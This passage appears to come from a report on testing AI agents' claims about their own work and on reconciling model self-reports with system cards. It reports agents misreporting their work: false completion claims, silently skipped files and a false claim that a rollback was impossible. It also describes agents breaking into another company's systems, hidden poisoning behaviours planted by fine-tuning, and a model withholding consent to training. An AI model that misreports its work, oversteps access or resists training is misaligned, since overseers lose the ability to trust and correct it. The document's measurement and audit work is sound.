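4. Fix the number of tasks and the rule for deciding before seeing any results. This is called preregistration, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, treats it as good practice for AI evaluations too.

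5. Run the test in the real deployment, with the system prompt, tools and safeguards that the company's staff use. Decide in advance how to count refusals and answers from a fallback model.

6. Record the result, even if it settles nothing.

### How many tasks

If the card is right, each task has a 98% chance of producing no false claim. The chance of seeing none in 50 tasks is then 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.36, so a clean run would not be surprising. If the agent is right, the chance is 0.999<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.95. Dividing the second number by the first gives a likelihood ratio of only 2.6, which measures how strongly a clean run favours the agent's account over the card's.

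With 300 tasks, the chance of a clean run is about 0.002 at the card's rate and 0.74 at the agent's, so a clean run favours the agent's rate by roughly 320 to 1.

The company can combine this ratio with what it believed beforehand. If it first thought the card's rate was ten times as likely as the agent's, the card's rate would still be about four times as likely after 50 clean tasks. After 300 clean tasks, the agent's rate would be about 32 times as likely as the card's.

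The run may not be clean, so the rule has to cover other results.

| False claims in 300 tasks | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 320 to 1 for the agent's 0.1% |
| 1 | 16 to 1 for the agent's 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.3 to 1 for the card's 2% |
| 3 | 27 to 1 for the card's 2% |

A sensible rule would be to prefer the agent's figure after zero or one false claims, prefer the card's after three or more, and leave the matter open after two. This rule picks the wrong figure 1.7% of the time if the card is right and 0.4% of the time if the agent is right.

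A high ratio doesn't prove that the agent's figure is correct, because the true rate could be something else. At a rate of 0.5%, for example, 300 clean tasks would still occur about 22% of the time. The rule of three gives a quick limit. If nothing goes wrong in *n* independent trials, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. It comes from asking which rate *p* would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

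(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

The limit is therefore 6% after 50 clean tasks and 1% after 300. About 150 clean tasks are enough to reject the card's 2%, but bringing the limit down to the agent's 0.1% would take about 3,000.

The limit is not an estimate of the rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that using such limits to be conservative may backfire. Suppose one agent makes no false claims in 50 tasks and another makes 20 in 1,000. A buyer who treats the first agent's 6% limit as its rate will choose the second agent, whose observed rate is 2%, although nothing in the first agent's record suggests that it is worse. Winkler and colleagues recommend using other available information instead, which here could include the card's rate.

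### What to count

The company also has to define what counts as a false claim. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, a report counts as unsupported only if the records contradict it. An agent that truthfully reports passing its own checks is not penalized if the code later fails a hidden test. In one instance, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unsupported report. It said that its final program produced the required output for both practice cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run.

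Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, used a broader rule that also counts claims the records don't fully support. They examined 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports.

A model's silence about files it skipped is harder to classify than a false claim. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and checked the logs to see which files the models had opened. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 8% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 36%. In another 54% of its runs, Grok missed files and didn't mention it, which Opus 5 never did. Grok looks far more honest if only false claims count, but counting silence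 as well raises its rate to 62% and leaves Opus 5's at 36%.

The company should follow the card's definition as closely as it can. If the card doesn't give one, the company can still measure a rate that is useful to it but can't use that rate to refute the card.

### When the card's rate fails the test

Zero false claims in 300 tasks would be strong evidence against a 2% rate in this company's work. The card could still be correct about the developer's tasks, which may have been longer or more tedious. Smyth and colleagues built large sets of files with scattered defects partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. Their rates varied strongly across the five scenarios they tested, and they warn against applying those rates to all work by agents.

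Anthropic reports a rate of 0.18% for "lying about its own work", while outside researchers find rates above 30% for related behaviour. The studies used different models, tasks and definitions, so neither figure refutes the other.

To find out whether the setting explains the difference, the company could run the agent on some of the card's tasks, if the developer has published them. If the agent makes false claims on about 2% of those and almost none of the company's, both results can be correct. If it makes almost none on either set, the company should ask the developer whether the model or the test has changed.

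### How a test can mislead

The calculations above assume 300 independent tasks. Running ten tasks 30 times each also gives 300 results, but if the agent either always or never makes a false claim on a given task, only ten of them are independent. At the card's rate, there would be an 82% chance of seeing no false claims in any of them. AI 800-3, a statistical report from NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar ones. The company needs to estimate the rate for the wider population, so it should use as many different tasks as possible.

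The best tasks are ones the company needs done anyway, because invented tasks may lack whatever causes the failure. In *Strangers to Themselves*, stand-in scenarios remained a poor guide even when the model writing them had seen the real questions. Ordinary work also gives the agent less reason to suspect a test.

A faulty grader can produce either result. If it wrongly flags 2% of honest reports, it will find about six false claims in 300 tasks from an agent that made none, which is the number expected at the card's rate. If it misses half of the false claims, the chance of finding none at the card's rate rises from 0.2% to 5%. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the agents' reports and logs and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It scored about 80% on a measure that gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight. A detector built on the same model, with guidance on common kinds of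 misreporting, scored 93%. Even that detector makes too many errors to measure a 2% rate on its own, so a person should check every flag against the log, as well as a random sample of the reports the grader passed.

The model may also change during the test. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), providers may alter the software or the model even under a name meant to identify a fixed version. The paper's method sends one token, requests one token back, and compares the probabilities the model gave to possible replies. It detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning, but it works only with APIs that return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the same problem for users who can see only the replies. The company could run such a check at the start, middle and end of a long test to see whether it can safely combine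 the results. If the check detects a change, the company needs to look at the periods separately, though the rate of false claims may not have changed.

A provider can also serve a degraded version of a model, for example one compressed to save money. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check that early results are broadly consistent with the developer's published scores. If the relevant published score is in dispute, the company can first run a different benchmark whose published result nobody questions.

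A good written record lets other people look for these faults. Under the network's guidance, evaluators should keep full logs, including the grader's, and record the model version, provider and settings. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also recommends reporting the prompts, scoring method, access conditions and uncertainty, and where to find the current version of the report. Reporting "no false claims in 300 tasks, upper limit 1%" is much more useful than reporting "0%".

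### What an ordinary user can do in ten minutes

Ten minutes of testing is too little to measure a 2% failure rate. Ten trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate as high as about 26%. But a single trial can refute a claim that something always or never happens. One successful rollback was enough to refute the Replit agent's claim that rollback was impossible.

A user can also check the particular work that matters to them. If the agent reports that it has read 40 files, many coding tools have a log that shows which ones it opened. If it reports that the tests pass, the user can run them. To test a claim that it can read long documents, the user can upload one and ask about a detail on the last page. These checks don't measure the agent's overall error rate, which the user may not need to know.

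Correct answers about a few unpredictable events from the disputed months may be enough to refute an early training cutoff, but confirming one takes the fuller test described earlier.

### What auditors can do with more access

| What the tester has | What they can settle |
|---|---|
| The product and ten minutes | Claims of "always", "never" or "can't", and whether one piece of work is done |
| Logs from many real tasks | Failure rates in that organisation's own use |
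| Some of the model's internals | Whether the model has changed, and sometimes whether a false statement was a lie |
| The developer's records and staff | Whether the developer ran the card's tests as described |

A company that deploys another firm's model often has what it needs to check claims that a task was completed. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes such a company as typically having logs, prompts, tool calls and retrieved documents, but not the model's weights or training data, and calls this grey-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for limited access to the model's internals, such as its activations or token probabilities. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could see rather than rely on the label.

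Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators. The lowest lets evaluators query the model and gives them basic information about it. The middle level adds access to some of the model's internals and details of the developer's tests, such as sample sizes and confidence intervals. The highest adds full access to activations and the developer's complete test reports. The test details may be more useful than the activations for settling a dispute over a rate reported in a model card.

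Time also limits what outside evaluators can test. The EU's code of practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. A week is enough to find obvious problems, but seldom enough to design a new test, correct its faults and run it again.

Access to internals can help when the dispute is about whether the model was lying. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small classifiers to detect lies by four open models. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internals, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and activations from one layer. However, the models had been instructed to tell these lies. On other kinds of lie, the average for classifiers with full access and the most data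 fell from 0.99 to 0.67. An auditor shouldn't rely on such a detector for false completion claims until someone has tested it on them, and comparing the claim with the log is usually simpler.

Auditors with access to the developer's staff and records can check the card itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. Audits at the first level last a few weeks and rely heavily on the company's own statements. At the second level, auditors spend several months rerunning a sample of the company's tests, interviewing its staff and confirming that the model they examined is the one in use. They could discover that a developer had published only its most favourable results. Brundage and colleagues judged the two highest levels, which are meant to expose deliberate deception, not yet feasible. They also want findings to lapse when their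 assumptions stop being true, so a result for one snapshot should not carry over automatically to the next.

Outside researchers can lack this kind of access even when they work at the developer's offices. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. They also report that OpenAI could redact non-public information from the researchers' report.

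### When no test is affordable

Sometimes the company doesn't need a test, because it would do the same thing whichever account were right. Suppose that checking the agent's work takes three minutes per task and always reveals any false claim. Checking is worth the time if the failure rate multiplied by the minutes lost to a missed false claim is more than three.

| Time lost to a missed false claim | Rate above which checking pays | If the card is right (2%) | If the agent is right (0.1%) |
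|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5% | Don't check | Don't check |
| 5 hours | 1% | Check | Don't check |
| 100 hours | 0.05% | Check | Check |

The disagreement matters only in the middle row. If the company can't run a test there, it should compare the time it would lose from each possible mistake. Checking every task when the true rate is 0.1% wastes 2.7 minutes per task on average. Not checking when the true rate is 2% loses 3 minutes. Because these losses are so similar, the company should check as long as it considers the card at least as likely to be right as the agent.

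In the cases Yang and colleagues followed, users had noticed a false or unsupported claim, and dealing with it took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time. An unnoticed claim could end up in a product or in the next agent's instructions.

When the possible harm is severe or irreversible, such as deleting a database or giving the wrong dose of a drug, the user should by default act on the less favourable account and check each time. When a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo, the user can try the task. Which account is less favourable depends on the decision, as does the right cutoff date.

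If neither account gives a usable rate, the company can use measurements of similar models. It can also limit what depends on the answer, for example by giving the agent a copy of the database or starting with tasks that someone will review anyway. If staff log the results of those reviews, the company will have its 300 tasks after a few months without paying for a separate test.

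## Bringing the model's account and the documentation into agreement

Developers could prevent many of the errors in self-reports described so far. A model may give the wrong name because nobody told it the right one, or the wrong cutoff because somebody put the wrong date in its prompt. Such errors are fairly easy to correct, but making a model's account of its failures match its system card is much harder.

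### Putting the facts in the system prompt

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of a page that gives the prompt in English, shows how much a developer can tell a model in a system prompt. The prompt, dated 9 November, gives the model's name, lists Anthropic's five most recent public models with the strings that programmers use to request them, and describes other Claude products. It also contains links for questions it doesn't cover. If a user asks about prices or message limits, Claude should say it doesn't know and refer them to the support site.

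Some facts in the prompt are too recent for Opus 5 to have learned in training. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended access to both to comply with American export controls. It restored access on 1 July. Without the prompt, Opus 5 might have told a user that the suspension never happened. The prompt gives the dates and instructs the model to confirm them if asked.

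Two other passages deal with changes of model. Users can switch models mid-conversation, so the prompt includes a warning that earlier messages giving another name or cutoff may be correct. Without it, Opus 5 might apologise for a mistake nobody had made. The prompt also covers the case where a user may have selected a Fable model and reached Opus 5 through a safeguard, so that Opus 5 can give the right explanation if the user asks why Fable is calling itself Opus.

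The best remedy available for names and cutoffs is probably to state them in the system prompt. This works immediately, and the developer can correct the prompt without retraining the model. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that Fable 5.1's system prompt and reference page both give its cutoff as June 2026.

However, these prompts apply only to Claude's website and apps. Variengien found that a model used through the API without a system prompt can usually name its family but not its version. For the version, the model string in the API's response is a better source than the model's answer. A developer could add the facts to every API request, but a mistake there can affect many products at once, as with the wrong date in GPT-5.4's prompt.

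Prompts also go out of date. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian edition of that model's page, contains the 9 June prompt, which describes Fable 5 as the most intelligent generally available Claude model. It lists Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 as the most recent models. By November, none of the four was on Anthropic's list. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), from September, describes Fable 5.1 as "the newest model" in its family, which stopped being true when Fable 5.2 came out. The Opus 5 prompt uses the safer phrase "currently selected version".

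Even the November prompt contains old information. It describes the rerouting of Fable requests as "very recent", five months after Anthropic introduced it. It also quotes an announcement that says Opus 5 takes over these requests. According to the Fable 5.1 card, Opus 5 took over requests about biology and AI research, but Opus 4.8 took over those about cybersecurity. Unless Anthropic has changed this since September, Opus 5 could answer a question about rerouted cybersecurity requests incorrectly by following its own prompt.

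A developer could avoid many of these errors by dating every statement that may change. It could also fill in the name, cutoff and list of models from the same database as the reference pages, so that a correction would reach both.

A published prompt may also be incomplete. Willison points out that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Cowork, its tools for programming and office work. In the ordinary app, Fable 5.1 described detailed rules for ending an abusive conversation that were not in its published prompt. When Willison asked about this, the model attributed the rules to separate blocks of text that Anthropic adds for particular features.

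In this case the model's account was probably more complete than the documentation. The model could have invented the rules, but it wasn't just repeating the older rule in Fable 5's June prompt, which was less detailed and asked for a single warning. An auditor who finds a statement with no basis in the published prompt should therefore consider that the model may be drawing on unpublished text.

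### Letting the model read its documentation

A system card can run to more than 200 pages, too long to include in every conversation. The model can instead search for the relevant page when a user asks. Willison notes that Anthropic's documentation site already offers a plain-text copy of each page, which models can read easily. But the Opus 5 prompt tells the model that it has no access to documentation, so the model depends on web search, which users can switch off.

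Retrieval can replace a guess with a current, specific fact if the model finds the right page. Safeguards can also interfere, as they did when they sent the early user's questions about Fable 5's card to Opus 4.8. A developer could exempt its own published documents from the classifiers, although attackers might then try to disguise harmful requests as questions about the card.

That user probably lost little, because Opus 4.8 could read Fable 5's card about as well as Fable 5 could. But a model that repeats the card gives the user no independent evidence that the card is right. If the model would report the card's 2% failure rate whether or not the true rate was 2%, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's confidence in the figure.

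A model with search may repeat what its model card says, and a user may then count the two as independent sources that agree. An auditor can avoid this mistake by asking the same question with search off and then with search on. If the answer changes to match the card, the card is the source. Retrieval is still useful for finding a passage in a long document, and the user can ask for the section and date and then read the original.

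A model could also retrieve records of its own behaviour, as *Strangers to Themselves* suggests. For example, a company could let its coding agent search the results of the last 300 tasks its staff had reviewed. The agent could then report accurately, without introspection, how often reviewers had found a false claim. Unlike a quotation from the card, this would be new evidence, but it would come from the reviewers, and the company could get it equally well from a spreadsheet of the same records.

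### Training models to predict their behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar also tested whether training could give models the self-knowledge they lacked. They fine-tuned four open models, each on records of its own behaviour. Each training example contained several questions of one kind, and the model had to predict how many of 100 similar questions it would answer with yes. The correct answer was the rate the researchers had measured for that model, such as 83.

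They then tested the models on 40 categories of question that they had left out of the training. The table shows how strongly each model's predictions correlated with a measure of its tendency to agree. The last column shows how much the training had changed that tendency.

| Model | Before training | After training, compared with new behaviour | After training, compared with old behaviour | Change in behaviour |
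|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Training the models to describe their behaviour made all four better at predicting it, but also changed the behaviour itself. Afterwards, Qwen's predictions matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Gemma's behaviour had changed little, and its predictions matched the old and new almost equally well. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that Llama, which changed most, was also partly describing its old behaviour. The table doesn't support this very well, since Llama's predictions matched its new behaviour better.

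A developer using this method would have to measure the model again after training it. If the description no longer fitted, the developer would need another round of training, which could change the behaviour again.

The improvement also didn't carry over to most other kinds of behaviour. On the sycophancy, bias, exam and tool-use tests that the researchers repeated, no model's average correlation for plain self-reports rose by more than 0.04 after this training. The clearest exception was Gemma's report on demographic bias, where the correlation rose from 0.00 to 0.41. Part of this rise occurred because training had made Gemma behave more like other models, so even a prediction made without consulting Gemma improved by 0.12. The remaining gain of 0.29 seems to be specific to Gemma.

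In another experiment, the researchers trained models on 30,000 examples to predict a property of their next reply, such as its second word. Binder and colleagues had used this kind of training.

| Model | Correct predictions about a single reply | Correlation of self-reports with measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% → 74% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34% → 70% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% → 65% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
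| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62% → 71% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

The models became much better at predicting single replies but hardly any better at predicting how often they would misbehave. A developer therefore can't treat accurate predictions of single replies as evidence that a model can predict how often it will misbehave.

*Strangers to Themselves* offers a tentative explanation. Training can teach a model to report information about a reply if that information is already in its activations. A rate across many conversations isn't in the activations, so the model has to memorise it. If this is right, teaching a model its sycophancy rate is much like teaching it its name. The model can learn the rates that the developer includes in training, but the developer has to update them for every new snapshot.

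### Training models to admit and report faults

Training may be more useful for getting a model to report faults in work it has just done. In December 2025, OpenAI described training GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its answer, listing the instructions it was supposed to follow and whether it had followed them. OpenAI rewarded the confession only for honesty. Admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for the answer, so training was less likely to teach the model to hide faults.

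In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure depends on both how often the model broke an instruction and how often it admitted this, so it doesn't mean that the model admitted 95.6% of its faults. A confession can cover only the faults that the model recognises, so it would leave out a wrong date that the model believes is right. But unlike a system card, a confession describes one piece of work, and the user can often check it against a log.

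Researchers have also trained models to report habits acquired in fine-tuning, for example with the adapters built by Kutsyk and Zieliński, described earlier. They tested seven hidden behaviours, including adding a poisonous ingredient to recipes only when the user asked for fish. Models using the earlier method, Introspection Adapters, reported some of these behaviours almost every time and others never. Where they failed, they confidently described a wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time. Kutsyk and Zieliński's method detected all seven at least some of the time.

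Kutsyk and Zieliński also describe Split Personality Training, which is closer to OpenAI's confessions. It gives the model a second, "honest" persona that reviews each answer and ends the review with a pass or a fail. The method had a 96% detection rate in an auditing exercise with Llama 3.3 70B.

A developer could use these methods before release to look for faults that its standard tests missed. It would then test each reported behaviour and add the confirmed ones to the system card. False reports would take the developer some time to check, but in a consumer product they would mislead users about the model.

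All training of this kind makes self-reports harder to use as evidence. If a developer trains a model to give a certain failure rate, the model may keep giving it after its behaviour has changed. A similar problem came up when Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances. The model's most frequent concern was that it might answer positively only because of its training, and it consistently withheld consent to training that would shape such answers. These statements are also products of training, so they are weak evidence of the model's preferences, but the problem they describe is real. Developers should disclose which self-descriptions they have trained directly, and leave some questions out of the training so that they can test whether the model can report anything beyond what it was trained to say.

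### Using a model to check the document

A model can also help correct the documentation. Before publishing the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, a near-final draft of the alignment section. Mythos 5 also had access to many of the company's internal Slack channels, including most of the discussion of the alignment assessment, and could use subagents (further copies working on narrower tasks) to investigate particular points.

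Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether the draft misrepresented the internal findings or left out important concerns. It also asked for a short opinion to publish, and told the model to avoid reading discussions of earlier reviews. The published opinion had to leave out competitively sensitive information, details that could help someone misuse the model, and claims that Anthropic couldn't support.

Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate and "unusually candid". The figures it spot-checked matched the underlying data, including one comparison that staff had corrected after finding a bug. Its reservations concerned what Anthropic had selected for the card:

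- Staff had grouped the sandbox incident with two other observations of worrying behaviour, which the card covered only as part of wider totals.
- The card did not mention a borderline result from the behavioural audit, on a sensitive kind of content. The result was within the margin of error, and Anthropic had since added protections in its products.
- The list of the audit's blind spots left out some that staff had identified, such as having few test scenarios for certain rare but serious behaviours.

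Anthropic agreed with the review's broad conclusions and published its reply. On the first point, it cited the need for outside approval mentioned earlier. On the second, it said it had omitted the result because the difference was within the margin of error. This is reasonable up to a point, since an audit with many measures will produce some bad-looking results by chance. But the card's summary mentions another difference within the margin of error, a slight drop in factual accuracy, so it could reasonably have included a sentence on this one too.

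The reply to the third point is less convincing. Anthropic argued that some behaviours are too rare to measure well with any feasible number of tests, and that this limitation is inherent to such tests. That may be true, but readers still need to know about the limitation, perhaps more so if nobody can remove it.

Mythos 5 was reviewing a document rather than reporting on itself. It is a different model from the one the card evaluates, and it based its opinion on internal messages and data, not introspection. A person with the same access could have done the same work. Even if Mythos 5.1 had reviewed its own card this way, the review's value would have come from the records it read.

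The review is a limited check on the developer. Anthropic chose the reviewer, wrote its instructions and controlled its access. Anthropic asked only about the alignment section, so the review does not cover the coding or biology scores. Mythos 5 had no access to in-person conversations, and it might favour the company that trained it. It showed no clear favouritism in Anthropic's test for bias towards Claude, but that test covered grading transcripts, not judging whether Anthropic had been open about its own findings.

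A model from another company would be a more independent reviewer. Willison has one of OpenAI's models summarise the changes in Claude's system prompts, partly because it is cheap but mainly because text from Claude's own prompt might affect Claude's assessment of the changes. Anthropic would have good reason to keep its internal messages from a competitor's model, but an outside auditor could run such a model under a confidentiality agreement.

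Despite these limits, readers learned from the review something that they could not have found by testing the model. Without it, they would probably not have known that there were two further observations.

### Rules for what models say about themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should not lie about itself or its reasoning, though it may decline to share information. If an operator gives Claude a different name and personality, Claude may avoid confirming which model it is, but it should not deny being Claude, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should be forthright about its knowledge, confidence, abilities and actions, especially where a user might overestimate the assistant.

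These rules can prevent a deliberate lie, but a model that gives the wrong cutoff by mistake breaks neither of them. They also affect how an auditor should interpret silence. A shop's chatbot that won't name the company behind its model may be following the shop's instructions rather than lacking the information.

The June system prompt for Fable 5, published by Anthropic, gives the end of January 2026 as the date after which the model can't answer reliably. It tells the model not to confirm or deny later events it can't check, and to suggest a web search instead. This makes the model less likely to wrongly deny an event, but it can also lead the model to withhold information it has, as GPT-5.4 did.

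### Testing self-descriptions before release

Developers could find many of these errors by asking the finished model about itself and comparing its answers with their documentation. They would need to do this in each product, because the system prompts and tools differ, and again whenever they changed the model or the prompt.

A model's account of its name, cutoff and features is simple to test. To test its account of its failure rates, developers could use the method in *Strangers to Themselves*, whose code and measurements are public. A developer that has already measured how often its model gives in to users on various subjects only needs to ask the model to predict those rates. It should also include the study's controls, such as asking the same question about AI assistants in general.

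The Fable 5.1 card has no section making this comparison. Anthropic does test related behaviour, such as whether the model falsely claims to have finished a task. It also checked whether Mythos 5.1 described its own circumstances consistently in repeated interviews. Its answers were highly consistent but, as with the questionnaires in Contreras's study, that doesn't make them accurate.

A developer that ran the comparison could publish the mismatches next to the card. The entries below are invented for an imaginary model.

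| Question | Where the developer asked it | Model's answers | Documented or measured fact | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is your training data cutoff? | API, no system prompt | "October 2025" in 18 of 20 runs | March 2026 | Warning added to the reference page |
| Can you send email? | Mobile app | "Yes" in 7 of 20 runs | Not available | System prompt corrected |
| How often do you abandon a right answer when a user objects? | All products | Median answer 1% | 14% in the developer's test | No reliable fix, so users should rely on the card |

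Such a list would be short and take little work to produce. It would be most useful for errors like the one in the last row, which the developer knows about but can't yet correct. Without the list, a user who asks the model would have no reason to doubt its answer.
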